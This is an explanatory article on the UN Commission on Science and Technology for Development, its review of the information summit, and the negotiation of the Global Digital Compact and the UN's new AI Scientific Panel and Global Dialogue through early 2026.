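# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and the review of artificial intelligence

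## How the Commission came to review the information summit, 1992–2023

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a United Nations body of 43 member states that meets in Geneva and advises the organisation on science, technology and economic development. Since 2006 it has also been responsible for reviewing each year how far governments and UN agencies have carried out the decisions of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on the internet and digital technology held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005. The Commission reads and debates reports and drafts recommendations, but it does not carry out inspections or enforce the decisions. When governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital cooperation and AI, in 2024, they already had a body with long experience of this kind of follow-up.

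### Place in the UN system

The Commission sends its proposals to the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states that coordinates the UN's economic and social work. ECOSOC reports to the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote.

The Commission came out of a reorganisation of the UN's economic and social work. Member states adopted the General Assembly's resolution on the overhaul, *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1992), on 13 April 1992, and ECOSOC created the Commission on 30 April. It replaced the "Vienna institutions", which were two committees and an inter-agency task force linked to a 1979 conference on science and technology in Vienna. The Assembly abolished them after expressing disappointment with the results of the conference's programme of action, according to *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, a profile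 by the STEPS Centre, a British research centre. The Commission first met in New York in April 1993. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) has served as its secretariat since July of that year, according to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*, and its meetings have since moved to Geneva.

ECOSOC elects the members for four-year terms. Africa has eleven seats, Western Europe and allied states ten, Asia nine, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, and Eastern Europe five. Competition for the seats is uneven. According to UNCTAD, ECOSOC elected Australia, France, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom by secret ballot in April 2026 and added Cuba by acclamation in July, but one Latin American and Caribbean seat was still vacant.

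The members hold one main session a year, which lasts five working days and usually falls in April or May. In the autumn or early winter, members and outside experts hold a shorter between-session panel to discuss the coming year's themes and sometimes settle procedural questions that the main session left open. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development* lists the most recent panel for 6 November 2026.

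### The World Summit and the task it left behind

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, organised the World Summit, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The Geneva meeting produced a plan of action with eleven "action lines", or fields of work, such as infrastructure, training and security, and UN agencies took responsibility for them. The Tunis meeting produced the Tunis Agenda, which called for, among other things, the Internet Governance Forum, an annual gathering where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups discuss internet policy but take no decisions.

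The Summit asked ECOSOC, in paragraph 105 of the Tunis Agenda, to oversee the follow-up and to reconsider the Commission's mandate, according to a 2006 ECOSOC meeting record (ECOSOC, 2006). The General Assembly repeated the request on 27 March 2006 in resolution 60/252, *World Summit on the Information Society* (UN General Assembly, 2006), which it adopted without a vote, according to a United Nations press release. In the preamble, the Assembly added the condition that following up the Summit "should not require the creation of any new operational bodies", so the work had to go to an existing institution.

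Four months later, in resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC (2006) gave this task to the Commission. The Commission became the "focal point" for follow-up across the UN system and kept its older work on science and technology. ECOSOC also added ten members, bringing the total to the present 43, and set the annual session at five days, at first as a trial.

Non-governmental participation required more care because the Commission was a body of states, whereas companies and civil society groups had taken part in the Summit, which many governments valued. ECOSOC recommended that outsiders take part in the Commission's work and, as an exception, admitted groups with Summit accreditation to the Commission's next two meetings. It also decided to preserve the Commission's "intergovernmental nature", so outsiders could speak but only states would make decisions.

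### One turn of the review cycle

The yearly review begins with reports that UN agencies submit, under a 2007 ECOSOC resolution, on what they have done to carry out the Summit's decisions. The secretariat puts these reports on the Commission's website. At least in the early years, the reports missed various relevant activities by non-governmental actors, as the United Nations acknowledged in a text on the work of 2008.

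Next the UN Secretary-General, with UNCTAD's help, turns this material into a single progress report, which the Commission debates at its annual session. In 2014 that session ran from 12 to 16 May, and more than twenty states sent representatives at ministerial level, according to CSTD's *Report on the seventeenth session* (2014). The members agreed on a draft resolution of 61 paragraphs on the Summit and a second one on science and technology in general.

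The Commission's drafts have no standing until ECOSOC adopts them. ECOSOC adopted the May 2014 draft on 16 July, as resolution 2014/27. A later CSTD secretariat report quotes the resolution's passage on gaps in international internet policy, which matches the draft almost word for word, so that passage, at least, was negotiated mainly in the Commission.

ECOSOC then informs the General Assembly through its annual report. The 2014 draft also asked the Secretary-General to report each year on whether the recommendations had been carried out, so one year's resolution supplies part of the next year's agenda. Every ten years the Assembly reviews the Summit as a whole. The Commission prepared its own ten-year assessment for the first of these reviews, in 2015.

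### What the Commission cannot do

In 2006, ECOSOC described the Commission's task as reviewing and assessing progress, sharing good practice, identifying obstacles, promoting dialogue, and advising ECOSOC. The Commission has no authority to bind a state, inspect a company or compel anyone to submit a report. Its drafts gain little legal force when they go to ECOSOC, which under the UN Charter can only make recommendations to states in this field.

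Eight years into the review, some UN agencies were still not cooperating actively in the follow-up, and in the 2014 draft the Commission's members could only urge them to start. In the same draft, members invited voluntary contributions to a trust fund that supported the review work, and thanked Finland and Switzerland, the two governments that had paid into it. The Commission has even less influence over private firms. In the draft resolution in CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), members called upon surveillance technology companies and social media companies to respect human rights, but the Commission has no way to check from inside a company whether it is doing so.

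The Commission relies on persuasion, so it needs its members to agree. Its annual resolution is weak evidence that they do, because states can hide a dispute behind general language. A working group told to produce specific recommendations has less room to do this, and the Commission ran three such groups on internet governance between 2011 and 2018.

### Improving the Internet Governance Forum, 2011–2012

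In July 2010 ECOSOC invited the Commission's Chair to set up a working group on improvements to the Forum. The group was to collect views from states and others and make recommendations "as appropriate". After negotiations, members agreed at the between-session panel that December that the group would include 15 states, plus the five that had hosted the Forum and the two that had hosted the Summit. Business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and intergovernmental organisations would each have five representatives as invited participants. The group would adopt its report by consensus.

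The working group on improvements to the Internet Governance Forum failed at its first attempt to agree on recommendations. Its chair, Frédéric Riehl of Switzerland, reported after two meetings in February and March 2011 that it could not finalise any. The United Nations' *Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2011) attributes this to a tight deadline, a complicated and politically sensitive subject, and wide disagreement between states over specific proposals.

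ECOSOC granted an extension, and the group reached agreement after three more meetings under a new chair, Peter Major, who had attended the first two as an adviser to Hungary's mission in Geneva. The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012) recommends that organisers build each Forum around a set of policy questions and publish documents showing where opinions converge and diverge. It also recommends that business, civil society and the technical community propose candidates for the Forum's advisory group, with the Secretary-General still making the final choice. Funding should remain voluntary, but donors should give more, and remote participants should have the same chance to speak as people in the hall.

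The group explicitly kept the Forum "non-binding, non-decision-making and non-duplicative". Members did not have to argue about whether the Forum should exist, because the Assembly had extended the Forum's mandate in December 2010, before the group first met. According to the CSTD's 2014 report, the organisers of the next Forum had taken the group's recommendations into account in their preparations.

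### "Enhanced cooperation", 2013–2014 and 2016–2018

The second subject concerned who should make internet policy. In paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised a need for "enhanced cooperation" that would let them carry out their roles "on an equal footing" (quoted to the Commission by Major, 2013, in *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*). Governments also promised in the agenda that the process would involve all stakeholders, and the Assembly repeated this promise in resolution 60/252. A government could therefore find support in the text for reading "enhanced cooperation" as a call for a new forum of states or as encouragement for existing organisations to work together better.

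In December 2012 the Assembly asked the Commission's Chair to form a group to examine this mandate and recommend how to implement it fully. According to UNCTAD, the group had 22 states, four from each regional group plus the two Summit hosts, and 20 other members, five from each of the same four constituencies as before. Major chaired it. ICANN's *Further analysis needed on enhanced cooperation* (2013) reports that at the second meeting, in November 2013, members reviewed 69 responses to a questionnaire, looking for common ground. ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names and had a stake in the outcome.

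The group met four times between May 2013 and May 2014 but agreed on no recommendations. In its 2014 draft resolution, the Commission attributed this to wide divergence on some issues, though consensus had emerged on others. The group left an unfinished inventory of internet policy issues and the international bodies already dealing with them, and the Commission proposed that its secretariat continue it.

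In its ten-year review of the Summit, in December 2015, the Assembly acknowledged that member states held divergent views on enhanced cooperation and asked the Commission's Chair to set up another working group on the subject. Like the earlier group, it had 22 states and 20 other members. The Brazilian ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho chaired it. The group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 and received 37 written contributions on its two guiding questions: what characterised enhanced cooperation, and what kind of recommendations to consider.

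CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) describes where the talks broke down. Some members wanted a new institutional mechanism, possibly an intergovernmental one, and others did not. Some proposals would have expanded the roles of the Assembly, ECOSOC or the Commission, so the Commission's own role was also in dispute. At the final meeting, members still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of the process, and decided to submit no recommendations. UNCTAD's *Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* records the same outcome.

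The difference in subject explains that result better than lack of time does. States could agree on how to run an existing forum without powers, but not on whether governments needed a new place to make policy. The Forum group reached agreement in five meetings over about a year. The second group on enhanced cooperation also had five meetings, over sixteen months, and could draw on its predecessor's work. All three groups had nearly the same composition. The Commission's design was not solely to blame, since the Assembly's members had been divided in the same way in 2015 and the Assembly had passed the problem down. But the Commission had no way to resolve it either.

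### Rapid technological change and the arrival of AI

AI came before the Commission less contentiously. From 2017 the General Assembly asked the Commission to consider what fast-moving technologies meant for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Digital Watch's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, a profile from a digital policy observatory, describes these requests. In resolution 72/242 the Assembly asked the Commission to give "due consideration" to the impact of key rapid technological changes, and UNCTAD prepared a paper in response. In resolution 73/17, of 2018, the Assembly asked the Commission to coordinate this work with the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, a separate UN arrangement for promoting technology that supports the goals. The Assembly returned to the subject in resolution 79/334 of September 2025.

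The requests shaped the Commission's choice of themes. In 2020 it took up rapid technological change, including AI, big data and robotics. It considered blockchain in 2021 and "Industry 4.0", the use of AI, robots and connected devices in manufacturing, in 2022. At panels held between sessions, delegates raised the misuse of AI, ethical guidelines and the limited representation of developing countries in discussions of AI governance.

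The Commission discussed AI as part of development policy, as one of several "frontier technologies" alongside genome editing and the internet of things. AI did not have its own priority theme until 2026. The Commission did not assess AI systems or the scientific evidence about them, and the requests did not provide the resources to start doing so. In the draft resolution in CSTD's *Report on the twenty-seventh session* (2024), members encouraged the Commission to keep considering rapid technological change within its mandate and "existing resources".

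## How the Global Digital Compact divided the work, 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, which is not legally binding, on 22 September 2024, during the Summit of the Future in New York. In the Compact, governments undertake to widen internet access, open up the digital economy, protect human rights online, and cooperate on data and AI. Two ambassadors, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, led the negotiations as co-facilitators, writing the drafts and revising them as delegations objected. Much of the argument was over which existing bodies would handle follow-up and whether the UN needed new ones.

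### What the Commission's secretariat offered

In CSTD's *Input to the Consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, written after the Commission's March 2023 session and before there was a draft Compact, its secretariat recommended a "central review mechanism" similar to the one for the World Summit. The secretariat argued that governments and other participants, particularly from developing countries, already found it hard to keep track of international digital processes, and that a separate system would make this harder. It added that the Commission had years of experience, and that the annual reports the Commission debated drew on contributions from more than 30 organisations. It suggested that states and others could use the Commission to monitor progress on the Compact, much as they did for the Summit.

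The offer did not extend to AI. The secretariat noted that a growing number of initiatives on the ethics of AI and machine learning risked fragmenting the subject, but it did not propose that the Commission assess AI or host talks on AI rules. It accepted that the Compact could cover areas the Summit "was not designed to address". It also called for a long-term platform for digital governance, without saying that the Commission should be that platform.

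The secretariat was arguing for its own institution's usefulness. It listed the 2018 report among its supporting documents but did not mention that the talks on enhanced cooperation had failed.

### The zero draft, 1 April

The co-facilitators gave the Commission a modest role in the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). They invited it to "consider how it can contribute further" to carrying out the Compact, especially on the digital economy and data governance. They also invited it to work with the UN Statistical Commission, which sets standards for official statistics, on a process for governments and others to agree on common definitions and standards for data.

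The Global Digital Compact assigned AI to new bodies. An International Scientific Panel on AI would report every six months, give early warnings where necessary, and support common definitions and methods of assessment. A global dialogue would bring together experts from government AI safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society once a year to compare their approaches to governing AI. The General Assembly would decide the terms of both.

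The Assembly would also review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting every two years, beginning in its 2025–26 session, and adopt a declaration that governments had negotiated beforehand. Two other proposals would create an AI fund with a target of 100 million dollars and an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate digital work.

Milambo defended these arrangements when the co-facilitators presented the draft on 5 April. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), he said they had aimed for a review that was concrete but light on institutions, and had followed the precedent of the UN's migration compact.

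### The dispute over duplication

Many of the governments that spoke that day doubted that the UN needed so many new bodies and processes. Switzerland argued that the review arrangements duplicated existing ones under the World Summit, including the Commission, and asked the co-facilitators to rework the paragraphs on the office, reporting and the high-level review. It added that a more complex system would exclude smaller countries with few resources. The European Union opposed new bodies that would duplicate or weaken existing ones. It wanted a strong role for the Commission, the Internet Governance Forum and the WSIS Forum, an annual meeting on the Summit's action lines.

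The United States wanted existing UN processes to handle the follow-up. Japan cited the UN's cash shortage and proposed matching each commitment to an existing institution's mandate before considering new institutions. Canada and Australia had similar concerns, and the United Kingdom asked for more evidence and detail before governments set up permanent structures such as the AI panel and dialogue.

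Uganda spoke for the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. The group wanted the UN to take a leading role in AI governance and all countries to participate equally, and it considered the draft's AI proposals a good basis. In the follow-up to the Compact, it wanted governments to lead and national sovereignty to be respected. But it too thought new bodies were worth discussing only if they filled gaps or strengthened existing arrangements, and it cited the same shortage of money. China, in its own statement, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for full use of existing mechanisms.

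Both camps could therefore complain about duplication. They differed more over how much AI governance belonged at the UN. The European Union questioned the added value of UN action and suggested that other forums might be better equipped for technical work such as standards, whereas the G77 wanted the UN in the lead. Not every government wanted a lighter review. Singapore, which also spoke for a group of 55 small states, said on its own behalf that it welcomed the two-yearly meeting because political leaders would be involved.

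Costa Rica supported the panel and the dialogue but asked where governments would take the decisions that the two were supposed to inform. It favoured a specific body for emerging technologies. The adopted Compact does not specify where governments would take these decisions.

No state or organisation that spoke at the meeting proposed that the Commission review AI. The European Union and Switzerland mentioned the Commission in connection with follow-up to the Compact as a whole. Switzerland also wanted to use existing institutions for AI governance but did not suggest the Commission for that work.

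The Commission also had supporters outside government. *Global Digital Compact* (Kulesza, 2024) opened a mailing-list discussion in which Amrita Choudhury wrote that "many" had suggested a joint role for the Commission, the Internet Governance Forum and other UN agencies. Together they would work out how to link follow-up of the Compact with follow-up of the World Summit after its twenty-year review. This proposal, too, concerned the Compact in general.

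The Commission discussed the zero draft at its annual session on 17 April, where the European Union's *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024) repeated the call for clear links between the Compact and the Summit review.

### How data governance came to the Commission

The Commission gained its one substantial task in a dispute over data governance, the rules under which governments and companies collect, protect, share and move data, including across borders. The G77 called data governance a priority on 5 April, and India complained that the zero draft took too little account of data sovereignty, the idea that a state should control data from its own territory.

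Revision 1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, issued on 15 May 2024, moved data governance to the General Assembly. The Assembly's President would appoint two co-facilitators to start talks in the 2024–25 session on an international framework and seek consensus by 2030. They would build on the work of the Commission and the Statistical Commission, but neither body would convene the talks. The revision also cut data governance from the invitation to the Commission, leaving only the digital economy.

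Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, again gave the Commission a role: holding a dialogue with governments and others on the principles of data governance. The Assembly would then appoint co-facilitators by the 2026–27 session to begin deliberations "towards international data governance arrangements". The Compact's co-facilitators also changed the general invitation to a request and added that the Commission should consider how to "strengthen its working methods".

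In a statement of 1 July, the European Union (2024) welcomed the link to the Commission because the EU "cannot support an intergovernmental framework" for data. In *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark also welcomed the link and stressed that non-governmental groups had to take part.

The working group first appeared in revision 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), on 11 July. It replaced the co-facilitated deliberations in the General Assembly. The co-facilitators now requested the Commission to "establish a dedicated working group" for a dialogue on data governance "as relevant for development", and encouraged the group to report on its progress to the Assembly by the 2026–27 session. Its recommendations could cover four subjects:

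- basic principles of data governance
- ways to make national, regional and international data systems work together
- the sharing of benefits from data
- safe and trusted data flows, including across borders

Instead of the Assembly negotiations, governments promised only to "continue discussions in the United Nations" based on the results. The wording on working methods was removed, leaving the request to "consider how it can contribute further". The adopted text kept both requests to the Commission without further change.

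Under the compromise, the European Union avoided a negotiation among states alone, and developing countries kept the subject inside the UN, with a report going to the Assembly. The Commission was a practical choice because it had run working groups with members from outside government, although most of those groups had ended without recommendations. The wording allowed for another failure, since a group can report on its progress without reaching agreement.

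Some civil society groups thought the result was too timid. At a consultation on 22 August, a speaker for the Indian organisation IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum criticised revision 3 for its "status-quoist vision of data governance", according to IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024). The speaker also accused governments of sidestepping the World Summit's mandate.

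### The AI panel and dialogue

The co-facilitators kept the new AI bodies in every draft but removed most of the detail about how the bodies would work. In revision 1 they widened the panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and dropped the six-monthly reports. They turned the dialogue into an International Contact Group, in which government officials responsible for AI safety and governance would meet once a year alongside major UN conferences.

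Revision 2 largely reversed these changes. The panel would again cover only AI and report annually, and its members would have to come from a balanced range of regions. The revision also restored the global dialogue, now as an annual meeting that "brings together Member States", with the panel's reports and other groups' views as inputs. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* pointed out that the panel no longer had to contribute to common assessment methods, definitions and taxonomies.

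In revision 3, the co-facilitators dropped the annual schedule for both bodies and restored the place of groups outside government in the dialogue. They still allowed the panel's work to inform the dialogue, but the adopted text omitted that link. That text committed governments to creating a panel to "promote scientific understanding" and a dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings.

Governments had agreed that the panel and dialogue should exist, but left everything else, including the difficult questions about their design, to a separate process. The Assembly's President would appoint two more co-facilitators in the 2024–25 session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms for both bodies. None of the drafts, nor the adopted Compact, gave the Commission a part in either body.

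### The review and the last weeks of negotiation

The critics of duplication had more success with the review of the Compact. In revision 1 the co-facilitators replaced the meetings every two years with a single meeting in the 2026–27 session and removed the negotiated declaration. They also named the Commission as a participant for the first time, together with the Internet Governance Forum and the agencies in charge of the Summit's action lines. In revision 2 they moved the meeting to the 2027–28 session and left open whether others would follow. By revision 3 they had dropped the mention of further meetings.

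The General Assembly kept responsibility for the review. The European Union and Switzerland had wanted to build follow-up around existing bodies, but they only got the Commission included in a list of contributors.

The co-facilitators tried to close the negotiations in July by putting revision 3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) reports that states broke the silence, which had a 16 July deadline, and criticises the fact that the text was still not public. States also broke the silence on a fourth revision, issued in late August. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), from the registry for German internet addresses, names India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia among those that objected. These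 states mainly criticised references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, so the Commission's role and the AI bodies do not seem to have caused this last delay.

Revision 4 changed the arrangements for following up the Compact. The passage on internet governance again included "enhanced cooperation", a phrase on which two of the Commission's working groups had failed to agree. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by an internet research organisation, interprets this as making it possible again for alternative bodies to monitor the Compact. Fiona Alexander (2024), writing to a mailing list on the Summit review, thought the follow-up now looked "a bit more grounded in existing mechanisms". In reply, Wolfgang Kleinwächter described the outcome as "status quo" for the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva and "status quo plus" for the Compact in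 New York, and warned of a growing imbalance.

The co-facilitators had long planned for the Secretary-General to map who was doing what to carry out the Compact. A late change in the adopted text also required him to reflect the map in his progress report on the World Summit, which the Commission debates every year. The Commission could therefore discuss the Compact's progress in 2025 without a new mandate to review it.

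### The Advisory Body's recommendations and the new digital office

The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, published its final report only days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a regular policy dialogue on AI governance
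3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network for building countries' AI capacity
5. a global fund for AI
6. a global framework for AI data
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The experts did not recommend a full international AI agency at that stage, but they thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

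Negotiators could draw on the Body's ideas before this report appeared. Milambo said in April that the zero draft's AI proposals reflected the Body's continuing work and an earlier Assembly resolution on AI. The Compact included the panel and dialogue, but governments left their design for later. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing, with no target amount. They called on existing standards organisations to collaborate but did not create an exchange. They also encouraged partnerships on AI capacity without setting up the proposed network. The Commission's working group would deal with data governance in general, not specifically with data for AI.

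The Secretariat office in the Compact had a wider remit than the one the experts proposed. It would coordinate all of the UN's digital work and absorb the existing office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Governments asked the Secretary-General for a detailed proposal, including staffing and renewal of the office's mandate, rather than creating the office in the text. The result was the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. By 9 April 2025 its head was addressing the Commission as the Secretary-General's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies (Gill, 2025, *Implementation of the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS process*, title page).

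Slides in the United Nations' *GDC Implementation* list the new office and the International Telecommunication Union as co-chairs of a working group of more than 35 agencies on digital technologies and the Compact. UNCTAD, the Commission's secretariat, was one of several vice-chairs.

### The final division

The verbs in a UN text show how firmly governments have committed themselves. When the Assembly "decides" to hold a meeting, the meeting needs no further approval, but a body asked to "consider" something may do so and take no action. The table sets out the main provisions of the adopted Compact.

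| Task | Body | Verb in the Compact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on data governance | The Commission, through a working group | "request" the Commission "to establish"; "encourage" the group "to report" | Report to the Assembly by its 81st session (2026–27) |
| Contribute further to carrying out the Compact | The Commission | "request it to consider" | None |
| Assess AI scientifically | Scientific Panel | "commit to" establish | None for the panel itself |
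| Discuss AI governance | Global Dialogue | "commit to" initiate | None for the dialogue itself |
| Settle the terms of the AI panel and dialogue | General Assembly, through two co-facilitators | "request" its President "to appoint" them | Appointment in the 79th session (2024–25) |
| Map who is carrying out the Compact | Secretary-General | "request" him "to provide" | Before the World Summit's twenty-year review in 2025 |
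| Propose a digital coordination office | Secretary-General | "request" him "to submit a proposal" | 79th session (2024–25) |
| Review progress on digital divides and development goals | ECOSOC and the UN's annual forum on sustainable development | "recognize the role" | None |
| Review the whole Compact | High-level meeting of the General Assembly, with input from the Commission and others | "decide to convene" | 82nd session (2027–28) |

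Of the items here, only the data working group required the Commission to create something new. Governments provided no money for it, so the Commission would have to run the group with its existing secretariat or find donors, as it had done for the World Summit review.

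## The new UN bodies on AI, 2025–2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 experts summarise existing research on AI in a yearly report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make rules, and neither deals with military uses of AI.

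Governments had promised both bodies in the Compact but left their design open. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the design talks, which began on 17 January 2025. Delegations disagreed most about how much control governments should have over the scientists and the Dialogue.

### What the G77 and China wanted

At the first consultation, the G77 and China asked for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to its outcomes (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). The group said little at that stage about the Panel's structure.

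On 19 February the G77 proposed a full design, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists assess the evidence and governments approve the summaries for policymakers. Government representatives would make up the AI panel's plenary, and member states would elect its steering bureau. Independent experts would do the research in working groups and could commission new studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The Dialogue would have two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation and standards and another for universities, industry and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions.

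The co-facilitators summarised the early consultations on 28 February in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They suggested a committee to oversee the selection of experts, "connected" tracks in the Dialogue, and a possible review of both bodies during the Compact's high-level review. They also suggested that the Dialogue seek synergies with other UN work on AI "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora".

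The G77 rejected all four ideas on 14 March 2025. It considered a selection committee unnecessary if states elected the bureau, and it wanted governments to lead the policy discussions, with other groups contributing technical and ethical insights. It saw no need for a high-level review of either body. It opposed combining meetings because the Dialogue could be a "unique platform" and should not be "relegated to a coordination mechanism". A year earlier, it had said that new bodies were worth discussing only if they filled gaps or strengthened existing arrangements. The two positions are compatible if the bloc saw AI governance as such a gap, but its emphasis had clearly moved towards a separate institution.

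### The European Union, the United States and civil society

The European Union wanted the Panel's scientists to work independently of governments and the Dialogue to be open to others besides states. Denmark, speaking for the EU when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said the bloc had consistently prioritized both, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, gives their side in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that they sought only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance, along with more say over nominations, and that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

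The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, although it forced a vote on another text at the same meeting. It stated its objections the following February, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record, and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The resolution gives neither body any regulatory power, which addresses part of this objection. The complaint about competence is broader and would also have applied to an AI review run by the Commission.

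Civil society groups worried that states would dominate the new bodies. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called for non-governmental groups to have a bigger role in choosing the experts and for a Dialogue that avoided "purely state negotiated outcomes". On a mailing list, Hosein Badran asked where the money for a new forum would come from, and Nicolás Fiumarelli asked how it would differ from existing UN initiatives, such as the Internet Governance Forum's policy network on AI (Badran and Fiumarelli, *Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI*, 2025).

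### From the zero draft to the resolution

The co-facilitators first proposed a two-level Panel. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

Revision 1, of 15 May, came closest to the G77's plan. It merged the two levels into one Panel of 40 members and added a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a 20-member appointment committee, with half its members elected by the plenary and half chosen by the Secretary-General. The plenary would discuss the Panel's work and offer input, a weaker role than governments have in the IPCC.

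The UN's revision 2 (2025), of 4 June, dropped both the plenary and the committee. The Secretary-General would recommend the 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. Global Partners Digital called the draft a "clear regression" and reported that the G77 could not support it either, because the bloc wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their national AI policies. In the UN's revision 3 (2025), of 24 June, the co-facilitators added a paragraph on such help and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which revision 2 had only encouraged.

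On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent delegations revision 4 under a silence procedure that gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The talks continued after that, and the web page *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August.

The wording on a political outcome changed in every draft. Under revision 1, the Assembly would adopt a declaration on AI governance. Revision 2 replaced this with a chapter in the Compact's review, and revision 3 with a separate resolution. Under the UN's revision 4 (2025), governments would negotiate a declaration that other groups could endorse. The final resolution provides only for "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings", held by the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue.

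| Demand | Who made it | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of governments over the Panel | G77 | No plenary; the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views |
| A state role in choosing experts | G77 | The Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to state nominations; the Assembly appoints |
| A broader role for non-governmental groups in choosing experts | Global Partners Digital | No such role |
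| Experts independent of governments | European Union | Members serve in a personal capacity; governments do not approve reports |
| A Dialogue separate from existing forums | G77 | A separate Dialogue, held alongside other UN meetings |
| Separate tracks for governments and others | G77 | One plenary for all, with a high-level segment for governments |
| One fixed location | G77 | Geneva and New York alternate |
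| No high-level review of either body | G77 | The Assembly "may" consider their terms during the Compact's review |

The G77 thus failed to get the structure it wanted for the Panel but did get a separate Dialogue. The European Union got most of what it wanted on the Panel. When the G77 joined the consensus in August, it warned other delegations that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building.

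### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

Panel members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Besides the annual report, they can issue thematic briefs when they consider them necessary. The G77 wanted a provision for commissioning new studies, but the panel's task is to analyse existing research.

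The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. The Assembly's President appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from each group of countries, who choose the topics and write a summary. The summaries will inform the consultations in 2027, and the result of those consultations will go to the high-level review of the Compact. The work of the Panel and the Dialogue leads to the General Assembly, and ECOSOC and the Commission have no role in this process.

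The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on all the agencies working on AI. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretariat also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The Panel's *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

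The provision for reviewing the two bodies became much weaker during the talks. Revision 2 required the Compact's review to cover them, but under the final text the Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" at its 2027–28 session. The resolution sets no expiry date and does not specify what happens if the Assembly does not decide. The first Panel members have terms running until February 2029, so they could still be in office well after the review.

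### The first year

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed everyone on the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

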